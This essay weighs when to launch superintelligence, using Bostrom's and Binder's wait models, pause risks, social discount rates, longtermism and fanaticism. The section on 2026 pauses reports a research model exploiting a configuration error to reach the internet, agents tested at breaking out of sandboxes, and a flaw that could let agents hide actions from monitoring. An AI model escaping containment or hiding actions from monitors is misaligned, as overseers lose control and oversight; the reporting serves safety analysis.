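An impersonal judge wants humanity to survive because she expects future lives to be good on the whole. In *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, Rozendal (2019) asks whether reducing extinction risk is valuable, given how uncertain that expectation is.

Suppose that every future life is either good, at 10, or bad, at −10. The share of bad lives at which a view starts to favour extinction, leaving aside the interests of people already alive, varies widely:

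| View | Share of bad lives above which it favours extinction |
|---|---|
| Total view | 50% |
| Thomas's hard version of the asymmetry | 50% (indifferent below that) |
| Critical-level view, with α at 5 | 25% |
| Total view, but with suffering counted ten times | 9% |
| Minimising complaints | any bad lives at all |

Even without special weight for suffering, survival can have negative expected value on the total view if bad futures could be larger than good ones. Suppose there is a 95 per cent chance of a future with an average welfare of 6, and a 5 per cent chance of one with twenty times as many people and an average welfare of −6. For each person in the good future, that future adds 5.7 to the expected value (0.95 × 6) and the bad one subtracts 6 (0.05 × 20 × 6), so the total is negative. Nobody has good estimates of either amount. Sidgwick's evidence that life is usually worth living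 concerned people of his own time, so we can infer little from it about distant societies.

None of this permits anyone to cause extinction. The people now alive have rights and mostly want to go on living, and the fact that an outcome is better doesn't mean we are allowed to kill people to reach it. The figures matter more for deciding which risks to work on. If a fifth of future lives would be bad, the average in the example is 6. Halving that share raises the average to 8, which on the total view is worth as much as raising humanity's chance of survival from 60 to 80 per cent. Thomas's rule counts the better average as a benefit to the future people the two policies have in common, but counts the better chance of survival only for its effect on people now alive. He concludes that very many views, including versions of the asymmetry, will support reducing the number and severity of bad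 future lives, and that many of them will imply that people alive today should make sacrifices for it.

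## How long to wait: one decision worked from both standpoints

Suppose a developer could launch a superintelligence today or wait while researchers make it safer. Bostrom calculated how long a wait would be best for people now alive. He set aside the impersonal analysis and does not appear to have published it, but a small change to his model gives a simple version.

Let *p*₀ be the chance that a launch today would kill everyone. While the developer waits, the risk falls at a proportional rate *s* a year, so after *t* years it is

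*p* = *p*₀ × *e*^(−*st*)

In the main example *p*₀ is 50 per cent and *s* is 10 per cent a year. Nobody knows either figure. (The risk falls continuously here, by about 9.5 per cent over a full year, so the waits differ slightly from those in Bostrom's tables.)

### The rule for people now alive

Let *m*₀ again be the yearly chance of dying before the launch and *m*₁ the chance after a successful one. Someone who survives the launch can then expect to live for 1/*m*₁ years. Waiting a little longer affects her in three ways, measured here per year of waiting:

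- Her chance of surviving the launch rises by *s* × *p*, which is worth *s* × *p*/*m*₁ years of life.
- She lives through the wait itself, which is worth one year.
- She has a chance *m*₀ of dying before the launch, which would cost her the (1 − *p*)/*m*₁ years that it offered her on average.

It is worth waiting as long as the two gains exceed the loss. They are equal when *s* × *p* + *m*₁ = *m*₀ × (1 − *p*), so the living do best if the launch happens when the risk has fallen to

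*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *s*)

With Bostrom's figures of 1/40 for *m*₀ and 1/1,400 for *m*₁, this is about 19 per cent. The risk takes about nine and a half years to fall from 50 per cent to that level.

### The impersonal rule

An impersonal judge wants humanity to get through, whoever is alive when it does. Let *h* be the yearly chance that something else, such as a war or a pandemic, causes extinction while the launch waits. This is a state risk, and the launch is a transition risk. Assume that a successful launch ends all such dangers, and that the years before it are negligible beside the future that follows. The judge then simply maximises humanity's chance of surviving both the wait and the launch:

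*e*^(−*ht*) × (1 − *p*)

Another year's wait makes the launch safer by *s* × *p* but exposes humanity to a loss of *h* × (1 − *p*). These are equal when

*p* = *h* / (*h* + *s*)

If *h* is 0.1 per cent, the judge waits until the risk is about 1 per cent, which takes about 39 years.

The two rules have the same form. Replacing *m*₀ with *h* and *m*₁ with zero turns the first into the second. The standpoints disagree because an individual is much more likely to die in a given year than humanity is, 25 times more likely on these figures. Here is what each launch date would mean for both:

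| Launch date | Risk at launch | Average years left to people now alive | Humanity's chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 50% | 700 | 50% |
| After 9.5 years | 19% | 899 | 80% |
| After 39 years | 1% | 545 | 95% |

The longer wait raises humanity's chance of survival by 15 percentage points. But people alive today would lose so much from the wait that launching today would be better for them, even with a 50% chance that it kills everyone.

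The gap is probably smaller than this. With the real death rate of about 0.8 per cent a year instead of Bostrom's 1 in 40, the living should wait until the risk is about 7 per cent, which takes about 20 years, or a little less if we allow for their ageing as they wait.

### Binder's model

The impersonal rule is a special case of a model that Binder published in 2021. In a footnote, Bostrom describes that model as a minimalist one that trades background risk against the risk of the launch. In Binder's model, humanity should launch when the proportional growth rate of its chance of a successful launch equals *h*. This condition applies to any pattern of safety progress. If the launch risk falls at a steady rate *s*, humanity should launch when that risk reaches *h*/(*h* + *s*).

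Binder also shows that a constant background risk limits how long anyone should wait, however dangerous the system is. After *t* years, humanity's chance of still existing is at most *e*^(−*ht*), so waiting can't be worthwhile once this falls below the chance of success today. If that chance is 50 per cent and *h* is 0.1 per cent, no wait longer than about 690 years can be worthwhile.

More worryingly, people who care mainly about their own survival or their own country's have reason to accept more risk. If a government with this priority thinks it has a 1 per cent chance each year of being destroyed in a nuclear war, it should launch at a risk of about 9 per cent, nine times the level that is best for humanity. Binder infers that spreading a safety technique might increase existential risk if the technique makes a launch safe enough for such a government but not for humanity.

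Suppose the technique lowers the risk from 15 per cent to 5, and the government launches at once. Without the technique, it would have waited about five years and then launched at 9 per cent, a higher risk. The technique therefore does harm only on the further assumption that something, such as a treaty or a more careful rival, would have stopped the government during those five years.

### Whether waiting buys safety

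The waits depend heavily on *s*. In each row of this table the risk starts at 50 per cent, and the living have a yearly mortality of 1 in 40 before the launch:

| Yearly fall in risk (*s*) | Yearly extinction risk from other causes (*h*) | Risk at which the living launch | Their wait | Risk at which the impersonal judge launches | Her wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 97% | none | anything under 100% | none |
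| 1% | 0.1% | 69% | none | 9% | 170 years |
| 10% | 0.1% | 19% | 9.5 years | 1% | 39 years |
| 10% | 1% | 19% | 9.5 years | 9% | 17 years |

If waiting does not make the launch safer, both the living and the impersonal judge would launch at once. The judge would accept even more risk than the living would, because a constant yearly risk will eventually end humanity anyway. Her extreme willingness depends on treating the years before the launch as negligible. If the yearly risk *h* is 0.1 per cent, humanity would last another thousand years on average without superintelligence, so a launch with a 99.9 per cent risk would be worthwhile only if success secured more than a million years. Her willingness also depends on assuming that a successful launch ends the other dangers. If it did nothing to reduce them, launching would only increase the total risk.

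With a starting risk of 50 per cent, the developer should launch immediately from the standpoint of the living if *s* is below about 2.4 per cent a year, but from the impersonal standpoint only if it is below 0.1 per cent. Between these figures, the first standpoint favours launching today and the second favours waiting for decades or centuries. Above 2.4 per cent, both favour waiting, but for different lengths of time.

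The time lost by waiting makes little difference to the impersonal answer. If humanity's future would end on a fixed date *T* years from now, each year of waiting loses 1/*T* of it, which has the same effect as adding 1/*T* to *h*. If *h* is 0.1 per cent, this increases it by a thousandth of its value for a future of a million years. For a future of a thousand years, it doubles *h*, and the wait falls from 39 years to about 32.

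This is the *r* × *T* rule applied one year at a time. If research removes a tenth of the risk each year, gaining a percentage point of safety doesn't take the millions of years that the rule would allow. Even with no other dangers and a future of a billion years, the best wait in the main example is about 177 years, by which time the risk is 1 in 100 million.

### When someone else might launch first

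So far we have assumed that a single developer decides. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan writes that the standard theory of investment under uncertainty predicts delay when a prospect is this volatile, yet the United States and China are speeding up while acknowledging that the technology might cause a global catastrophe. Tan explains this as a game of preemption, in which each side has a reason to move before the other.

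We can add a rival to the impersonal rule. Suppose there is a chance *c* each year that a less careful developer launches first, with a risk *q* of killing everyone. The careful developer should then launch when the risk of its own system has fallen to

*p* = (*h* + *c* × *q*) / (*h* + *s* + *c*)

If *c* is 10 per cent and *q* is 50 per cent, this is about 25 per cent, and the wait is under seven years. A developer who cares only about humanity's long-term survival would therefore launch sooner than people alive today would want if there were no rival.

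This is a dangerous argument, because every developer can use it and each is likely to think the others are less careful. It also shows how much an agreement could achieve, since in the example, one that reliably stopped the rival would lower the risk at which the careful developer should launch from 25 per cent to 1 per cent.

### How a pause can backfire

Real pauses have effects besides delaying a launch. Bostrom lists over a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could make things worse, and most of them correspond to some part of the rule.

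Several possible problems with a pause would reduce the safety gained from a year of waiting. Badly designed regulation might add paperwork without reducing the dangers. Developers might move to less cooperative countries, or work in secret. If the pause exempts national security, the work might shift to the military, where there is less openness and perhaps less competent safety research. AI companies might also unite against a campaign for a pause and sideline safety researchers. And if the pause comes too early, or people call for one and no catastrophe follows, the public may be less willing to accept one when it would be useful.

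Others would make the wait itself more dangerous. A pause leaves the world exposed for longer to existing AI systems and to other hazards that better AI might have reduced. A recession could make people see the world as a fight over limited resources. Countries might accuse each other of cheating on a treaty, and talk about the technology's importance could intensify their rivalry. Some campaigners might become violent.

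A pause might also make the eventual launch riskier. If hardware and algorithms keep improving while nobody trains large systems, progress could be explosive once the pause ends, and people would have had no chance to get used to weaker systems first. Finally, some effects might be permanent. Enforcing a pause might require powerful controls that move the world towards totalitarianism, or the pause might become a permanent ban.

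The list is a good reason to be careful about how to pause, but it is a weaker reason not to. Bostrom himself notes that even a failed campaign could have good effects, such as more money for safety research or more serious preparation. Many of the dangers also belong to particular kinds of pause, and he compares three:

- A leading developer can use up some of its lead on extra precautions. This needs no new authority and ends by itself when a competitor catches up, but it lasts only as long as the lead, which Bostrom puts at a few months at present.
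- A government can impose a moratorium. This can last longer, but it brings more risk of bureaucracy, military control and a pause that nobody ends.
- Countries can agree on a ban. With strict verification this avoids some of the problems of acting alone, but it is the most likely to become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere. With weak verification, the least cooperative countries carry on.

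He also suggests a more limited agreement, in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and inspectors check that both countries' biggest data centres are idle.

The danger of a permanent ban is the easiest to compare with the benefits. Suppose that, from the impersonal standpoint, a permanent ban would be as bad as extinction, which is roughly Bostrom's view of never developing advanced technology. In the main example, a ten-year pause is then better than launching today if the chance that it becomes permanent is below about 38 per cent. This limit also depends on how much the pause improves safety, and it falls to about 8 per cent if safety research removes only 1 per cent of the risk each year.

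### What the pauses of 2026 bought

Two AI companies paused training in 2026 for safety reasons. Their pauses provide some of the limited evidence on how developers use extra time, though neither company was deciding whether to launch a superintelligence.

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The suspension lasted 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company used the time to strengthen its defences and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in a data compression tool that much of the web uses. OpenAI said it had fixed the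 flaws they found in its defences, and it resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked.

This fits Bostrom's claim that people learn quickly once they can work with the actual system. But it is much better evidence that a short pause can expose security flaws than that a pause can make a system's aims safer. Three weeks after training resumed, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

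Anthropic's delay was planned. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued that developers should slow the growth of AI's abilities so that safety work has time to keep up, and should "make wise use of the time we gain". He also described how delay can harm people alive today. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) argued that AI risk depends on how people build and govern the technology, and rejected the picture of it as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. In the model, this means that *p*₀ and *s* depend partly on what we do.

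By then Anthropic had postponed its next model's pre-training, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November until at least January. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that no incident prompted the delay, that dozens of technical staff had moved to safety and security work and more than 100 would follow, and that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and that Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its security progress by January.

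La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic also introduced an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after training a new model, the company will not use it for research into making the next one more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring a similar wait of 60 to 90 days for models that are much more capable than earlier ones, with an exception for safety work. Such a rule gives safety researchers a head start with each new system, as in Bostrom's strategy of pausing late.

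Outsiders can check little of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that the company decides for itself when its safety work is good enough. The company's share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in October. The post takes this as a sign that Anthropic really did postpone something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but objects that the company later presented the same fact as leadership on safety.

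It is also unclear whether the delay slowed Anthropic down overall. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports a claim that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. If that is right, work that once took a year now takes 26 weeks, and a six-week delay would raise that to 32, still well under a year.

A six-week delay needs to lower the risk only slightly to be worthwhile. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent and the delay pushes the launch back by the full six weeks. About 7 million people die in that time, at 170,000 deaths a day. With Bostrom's mortality figures, the delay is good for the living if it lowers the risk by about a fifth of a percentage point. From the impersonal standpoint, about a hundredth of a point is enough. No existing test could detect either change, so people can't tell whether the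 delay was worth it by counting repaired flaws. They have to judge whether the repairs deal with the problems that might kill everyone.

The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, does not believe that competent work and moderate caution will make superintelligence acceptably safe. He does agree that careless developers can make the risk much worse and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems.

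We can represent this doubt by supposing that 20 percentage points of the initial 50 per cent risk remain however long the developer waits, while the other 30 shrink by a tenth each year. The impersonal judge should then wait about 36 years and launch at a risk of about 21 per cent, while the living should wait between six and seven years and launch at about 35 per cent. The waits are only slightly shorter than before, but the risks at launch are much higher. Both should wait longer if there is a reasonable chance that the missing understanding will come with time, though repairing 18,000 security problems would be little evidence that it will.

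## Whether distant effects should count in full

In arguing for putting safety before speed, Bostrom gives a life in the year 100,000 the same weight as a life today and assumes that avoiding a catastrophe now would give humanity a good chance of lasting that long. A critic can agree that adding happy people makes the world better and still reject either claim. She may also doubt that anyone can trace a policy's effects so far ahead.

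### The Ramsey formula

Economists compare benefits at different dates with a social discount rate, *r*, the percentage by which a benefit loses value for each year that society waits for it. A benefit *B* that arrives in *t* years has a present value of *B*/(1 + *r*)^*t*. Many governments set the rate with a formula named after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review that the British Treasury commissioned, give the Treasury's version:

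*r* = δ + μ*g* + *L*

- δ is pure time preference, which reduces a benefit only because it comes later.
- μ*g* allows for later people being richer. Consumption per person grows at a rate *g*, and μ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer (the growth models called it γ). If μ is 1.25, an extra pound is worth 2.4 times as much to someone with half the income.
- *L* allows for catastrophe, meaning the chance that some disaster prevents the benefit from arriving at all.

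The British discount rate was 3.5 per cent. This was the sum of 0.5 per cent for pure time preference (δ), 1 per cent for the risk of catastrophe (*L*), and 2 per cent for growth in consumption per person (*g*), with growth multiplied by an elasticity of marginal utility (μ) of 1.

Someone who rejects pure time preference (δ) can still discount for the other two reasons. But the growth term has little to do with extinction, because a rich descendant may gain less than we would from a thousand pounds without gaining any less from being alive. The Treasury followed similar reasoning when it left the growth term out of its separate 1.5 per cent rate for health. So when a policy affects whether later people live at all, only δ and *L* remain as reasons to discount their lives. An impersonal judge already counts *L*, since people who never live get no benefit, but she objects to δ.

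### The rates governments use

British departments must follow HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013) when they propose significant public spending. The Treasury updated it on 28 October 2026 to change its approach to discounting. The University of York (2026) reported that the government has lowered the headline discount rate to 3 per cent, accepting 15 of a review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part.

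Freeman and Groom reached 3 per cent by changing most of the formula. They kept δ at 0.5 per cent, raised μ to 1.25 and cut expected growth to 1.5 per cent. They then subtracted half a point because economic disasters might leave future people poor, and that risk makes saving for them more valuable. That gave 1.875 per cent, which they rounded up to 2 after comparing it with bond yields, a survey and other countries' guidance. The last percentage point is still *L*, but they now justify it by noting that most public projects bring the largest benefits when people are already well off.

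By this reasoning, projects that bring benefits in a crisis should have a lower discount rate. Freeman and Groom recommend 1.5 per cent for pandemic preparedness and for defences against the largest terrorist attacks.

Freeman and Groom also recommend lower discount rates for more distant years, because nobody knows how fast the economy will grow. Suppose the right rate for the next 200 years is equally likely to be 1 or 3 per cent. A benefit at the end of that period is then worth either 13.7 or 0.27 per cent of its full value. The average is 7 per cent, which corresponds to a steady rate of about 1.3 per cent, lower than the 2 per cent average of the two rates. HM Treasury previously used 3 per cent for years 31 to 75 and 2.5 per cent after that, and stopped counting at 125 years. Freeman and Groom recommend 2.5 and 2.25 per cent for the same periods. Under their schedule, a benefit 125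 years away keeps 4.5 per cent of its value, compared with 2.7 per cent under the old one. If the project qualifies for the lower rate, the benefit keeps 28 per cent. Beyond 125 years, they would replace the discount rate with an explicit analysis of welfare.

The United States has returned to higher discount rates. In 2023 the Biden administration revised Circular A-4, the federal guidance on analysing regulations. The revision replaced rates of 7 per cent for effects on investment and 3 per cent for effects on consumption with a single rate of 2 per cent, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. The White House budget office rescinded the revision in February 2025 and restored the 2003 version (*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). Two months later, Vought's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) restored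 the 1992 guidance on federal programmes, which has a standard rate of 7 per cent. However, the 2003 circular lets agencies test a lower rate when a rule affects later generations.

Here is what £1 million in 200 years is worth today at a constant rate:

| Yearly rate | Value today |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | £819,000 |
| 1.5% | £50,900 |
| 3% | £2,700 |
| 7% | £1.33 |

Raising the annual discount rate from 0.1 to 3 per cent shrinks the present value of a benefit 200 years away about 300-fold. The choice of rate is likely to matter more than any estimate of what a policy will achieve by then.

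### What pure time preference does to the case for safety

The fast policy from the first example gives 8 billion people ten more years each, but adds to the risk of extinction. Suppose those years come 40 years from now and humanity would otherwise continue at its present size for a million years. The next table shows how much added risk an impersonal judge should accept at different rates of pure time preference:

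| Pure time preference | Added risk at which gain and loss balance |
|---|---|
| None | 0.001 percentage points |
| 0.1% a year | about 1 point |
| 0.5% a year | about 4 points |
| 1.5% a year | about 7 points |

Discounting future effects by even 0.1 per cent a year makes someone who takes the impersonal standpoint nearly a thousand times more tolerant of risk. At 1.5 per cent, an endless future counts for only as much as 67 years would without discounting. Someone who applied that rate and counted only people now alive would accept between 14 and 15 percentage points of risk, so the two standpoints would differ by a factor of about two instead of 20,000.

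Pure time preference weakens the case for safety and strengthens the case for speed. At a rate of 1.5 per cent a year, each year of delay reduces the future's value by 1.5 per cent, so by the *r* × *T* rule a percentage point of safety justifies a wait of up to about eight months.

### Whether later lives matter less

Ramsey sided with Sidgwick against pure time preference in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), where he called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed a weak imagination. (Three years earlier he had told a Cambridge discussion society that the eventual death of the world didn't trouble him, because "its present value at compound discount is almost nothing".)

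In *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992), Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen imagine that you have just turned 21 and learn that you will soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted an extra helping of dessert. If pure time preference is legitimate now, it was also legitimate in Cleopatra's time. At the Treasury's rate of 0.5 per cent, one life then would have outweighed about 28,000 lives today. At 1.5 per cent, it would have outweighed 18 trillion, far more people than have ever lived.

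Parfit thought people defend discounting future effects by pointing to things that only tend to go with time, such as uncertainty. If later effects are often less certain, we should discount for the uncertainty itself. Effects on the other side of the world are often less certain too, but nobody proposes discounting them for their distance.

Kenneth Arrow, who won the Nobel prize in economics, defended pure time preference in *Discounting, Morality, and Gaming* (1999). He found it reasonable to treat all generations alike, but thought this would demand too much of each of them. Whatever one generation saves can benefit every later one, so an impartial planner will ask people to save enormous amounts. In a simple economy where investment always earns a return ρ, the best share of income to save is

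(ρ − δ) / (μ × ρ)

If μ, the elasticity of marginal utility, is 1.25 and there is no pure time preference, the optimal saving rate is 80 per cent of income. Most countries save roughly a quarter of their income, and few people would think it wrong to save less than 80 per cent.

A small rate of pure time preference doesn't solve Arrow's problem. If ρ is 5 per cent, setting δ at 1.5 per cent still leaves people saving 56 per cent of their income. Reducing that to a quarter requires a δ of about 3.4 per cent, at which one life today outweighs 800 lives in 200 years. A more plausible answer is that there is a limit to what morality can demand of anyone. Such a limit might excuse people alive today from giving up decades of medical progress for their descendants, but it gives them no reason to think a distant disaster matters less, and it doesn't entitle them to cause one.

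Arrow also thought that people may favour themselves and those close to them over strangers. Parents may favour their children, and perhaps a generation may favour its grandchildren over people it will never meet. Cowen and Parfit reply that this is a reason to discount for weaker ties, not for time, and that the weight we give people should never fall below what we owe complete strangers. Under a constant yearly discount rate, that weight keeps falling towards zero. They add that special ties don't excuse serious harm, since we may not poison a foreign river just because none of our relatives will drink from it. Special ties therefore justify giving some extra weight to people now alive, and so to speed, but not treating a catastrophe in 500 years as negligible.

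### Stern and Nordhaus

A third defence of pure time preference starts from how people behave. It was central to a dispute between the climate economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus.

The Stern Review, which the British government published in 2006, set pure time preference at 0.1 per cent a year, only to allow for the chance of human extinction. That rate implies nearly a 10 per cent chance of extinction each century. Adding μ times growth (1 × 1.3 per cent) gave a discount rate of 1.4 per cent, and Stern called for strong, immediate action on emissions. Nordhaus used 1.5 per cent for pure time preference, 2 for μ and 2 per cent for growth, which gives a discount rate of 5.5 per cent, and recommended a carbon tax that starts low and rises. A benefit 100 years away keeps 25 per cent of its value at Stern's rate and half a per cent at Nordhaus's.

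Nordhaus chose his figures to match the returns that people earn on their savings. He argued that if people won't lend their money for less than 5 per cent, a government shouldn't put it into climate policies that return 1.4 per cent. In *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007), he imagined a flaw in the climate that will cost 0.1 per cent of consumption every year for ever, starting in 2200. Stern's assumptions imply that we should pay up to 56 per cent of a year's world consumption to remove the flaw today. If we raise pure time preference to 1.5 per cent and change nothing else, the figure falls to about a third of 1 per cent.

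Nordhaus has a strong point that if the Treasury can invest at 5 per cent, our descendants may be better off with the invested fund than with a climate policy that returns less. But the fund would be useless if humanity died out. Market returns also reflect how people trade their own consumption now against their own consumption later, and people born in 2200 take no part in those markets.

About two-thirds of the gap between Stern's discount rate of 1.4 per cent and Nordhaus's 5.5 per cent comes from the growth term, which is 1.3 per cent for Stern and 4 per cent for Nordhaus. Nordhaus found that he could keep Stern's 0.1 per cent rate of pure time preference, raise μ to 3, and get almost the same carbon tax as with his own figures. So an economist can think Stern's climate policy too costly without giving future people less weight. For extinction, the dispute is mainly over the rate of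 pure time preference, which is 0.1 per cent for Stern and 1.5 per cent for Nordhaus.

### Strong longtermism

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill work out what follows if distant lives count in full. They argue that in the most important decisions people face today, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future (say, from a century from now onward), and does much more good there than in the near future. They also argue that we ought to choose one of these options in such decisions.

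"The Case for Strong Longtermism", by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, starts from the number of people who might live. Its main estimate is 10²⁴ expected future lives, mostly because humanity might spread beyond Earth or create digital people. It also uses a low estimate of 10¹⁸ and a restricted one of 10¹⁴, which roughly corresponds to humanity staying on Earth for as long as a typical mammal species lasts.

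"The Case for Strong Longtermism" estimates that spending $1 billion well on AI safety would lower existential risk by at least 1 in 100,000. At that rate, each $100 lowers the risk by one in a trillion, which saves an expected trillion lives on the paper's main estimate of the future population, a million on its low estimate, and 100 on its restricted one. The best charities that distribute malaria nets spend several thousand dollars for each life they save. Even on the restricted estimate, then, spending on AI safety saves thousands of times more expected lives per dollar.

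The figure of 1 in 100,000 is a judgement, unsupported by any trial or track record. But on the restricted estimate, safety would still do better even if the figure were a thousand times too high. The argument is more vulnerable on the number of future lives, because humanity must survive every later danger to reach even 10¹⁴.

### If the danger never ends

Many people who want to put safety first also believe existential risk is high. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put it at one in six over the next century. David Thorstad argues in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) that a high risk can make reducing it less valuable, because a civilisation that survives this century will probably not survive the next few.

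Suppose the risk in every century is *r*, and each century that humanity survives has a value of 1. The expected value of the future is

(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + … = (1 − *r*)/*r*

If humanity survives the present century, that century and later ones are together worth 1/*r* centuries. Lowering only this century's risk by *x* is therefore worth *x*/*r* centuries.

| Risk in every century | Expected future | Value of 1 point less risk this century | Value of removing all risk this century |
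|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,900 years | 100 years | 100 years |
| 10% | 900 years | 10 years | 100 years |
| 20% | 400 years | 5 years | 100 years |

Making this century perfectly safe is worth one century of civilisation, whatever the risk, which is a large but not astronomical amount. If the risk is 20 per cent in every century, even an impersonal judge who rejects all pure time preference should accept the fast policy, because it gives everyone about ten more years and its extra percentage point of risk takes away the equivalent of five.

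The case for safety recovers if the present is unusually dangerous and later centuries will be much safer. Philosophers call this premise the time of perils. Here the risk is 20 per cent a century for a while and then drops to 0.01 per cent:

| How long the 20% risk lasts | Value of 1 point less risk this century |
|---|---|
| This century only | 10,000 years |
| 10 centuries | about 1,350 years |
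| 20 centuries | about 150 years |
| For ever | 5 years |

The risk has to fall soon and by a large amount. Even a 1 per cent chance of lasting a billion years requires an average risk of less than about 1 in 2 million per century, and no one has shown how a civilisation with powerful technology could become that safe.

Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting such a fall. One is that people will settle other planets, but a colony on Mars would protect humanity much less against a hostile superintelligence than against an asteroid strike. Another is that richer societies buy more safety, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, though that depends on governments responding well. People who expect a superintelligence to protect humanity have a better argument, because it could keep watch everywhere and wouldn't tire. But they have to explain why a technology that is so dangerous now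 would later become so reliable. One possible answer is that building it is a transition risk, which humanity faces only once.

Thorstad's argument is limited because it is hard to be confident that we are not in a "time of perils", a dangerous period that will end. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the danger ends with this century, and it otherwise lasts for ever, making this century one percentage point safer is worth about 1,000 years. Even if the chance is only 1 in 1,000, the same improvement is worth about 15 years, three times as much as if the danger were certain to last. The argument therefore weakens the claim that safety matters more than everything else for anyone who finds the time of perils very unlikely, but does little to weaken it for someone who thinks the question is open.

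His argument also affects the case for speed. If the risk stays high, the future is short, so losing a few years of it matters more and the case for haste looks stronger. But the impersonal argument for getting through a dangerous period quickly also assumes that the danger will end.

### Tiny chances of enormous value

If even a 1 in 1,000 chance of lasting safety can dominate the calculation, a 1 in a trillion chance can too, provided the future it leads to is large enough. Philosophers use the term fanaticism for the view that, for any certain good, however large, some gamble with a minute chance of a big enough prize is better. Bostrom made fun of this view in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), in which an unarmed mugger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising a fantastically large reward.

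There is a serious argument for fanaticism, though. A policy with a 99 per cent chance of saving ten million lives seems better than one that is certain to save a million. Multiplying the chance by 0.99 again and the number of lives by ten seems better still, and so on. After 3,000 such steps, the chance of saving anyone is less than one in ten trillion. Yet if each step is an improvement and "better than" is transitive, this last gamble is better than saving a million people for certain.

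In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024), Beckstead and Thomas show how hard it is to avoid the conclusion that we should give up a sure good for a tiny chance of an enormous one. A series of trades leads to this conclusion, each offering a much larger prize for a slightly lower chance of winning. One way to avoid it is to refuse one of the trades, which means turning down a prize of any size to avoid a very slight drop in the chance of winning. Another is to deny that "better than" is transitive. Both options are unattractive, but so is accepting the conclusion.

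Governments deciding about AI don't need to settle whether very small chances should count. A policy that lowers the risk of extinction by a percentage point has a 1 in 100 chance of preventing it, and people buy insurance against much less likely events. The objection is more serious for a single donor, whose $100 has a one in a trillion chance of preventing extinction on Greaves and MacAskill's figures. But if we ignore every chance that small, we must say that ten million people who each give $100 achieve nothing, while a government that spends the same $1 billion lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000. It makes more sense to judge the donations by their combined effect.

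Someone might take a 1 per cent change in extinction risk seriously but give no weight to the remote possibility of 10²⁴ lives. She might plan for a future of only a thousand years, in which case one percentage point of added risk would roughly cancel out the fast policy's benefit to the living. The objection to fanaticism therefore threatens the claim that any gain in safety is worth any delay. It equally threatens the impersonal argument for speed, that each second of delay wastes trillions of lives, because both depend on settling the stars. It doesn't affect the argument that faster medical research would save people now alive.

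Accepting fanaticism wouldn't clearly favour safety either. A fanatic has to consider the tiny chance that starting earlier would secure a future vastly bigger than anyone has imagined, and the tiny chance that starting later would. Her choice would depend on which chance she guessed had the greater expected value.

### Whether anyone can foresee the effects

In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman describes a bandit in ancient Germany who spares the life of a pregnant woman whose distant descendants include Adolf Hitler. The bandit could not have known this, and we are no better able to predict the effects of our own acts over two thousand years. If distant effects count in full, they may outweigh all the effects we can foresee.

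Greaves answers part of the worry in *Cluelessness* (2016). When you help someone across the road, you slightly change the timing of many later events, which affects which children are born. You might cause a tyrant's birth, but you have no more reason to expect that than to expect to prevent one, so you can treat the two possibilities as cancelling out and act on what you can foresee.

Cases are harder when we have reasons on both sides and no good way to weigh them. A charity that saves children from malaria also affects population size, the economy and politics for generations. There are arguments that each of these effects is good and arguments that it is bad, so we can't assume that the effects cancel out.

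Extinction has at least one predictable distant effect. Nobody can say what civilisation will be like in a million years, but if humanity dies out this century, there will be no human civilisation then. Greaves and MacAskill use this to answer the objection that distant effects are unpredictable. Detecting asteroids, for example, makes extinction slightly less likely, and it is hard to think of a comparably strong reason to expect that it would make extinction more likely.

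AI policy differs from asteroid detection because a pause in AI development can backfire. Suppose a pause will either lower existential risk by 1 percentage point or raise it by 1 point. If the chance that it helps is 60 per cent, it lowers the risk by 0.2 points on average, which is worth a lot if the future is long. But if the evidence supports any figure between 40 and 70 per cent, the average effect could be anything from a rise of 0.2 points to a fall of 0.4. Some philosophers think that a person with such unsettled beliefs has no duty to choose either way. Others think she should pick a best estimate and act on it, since she has to do something.

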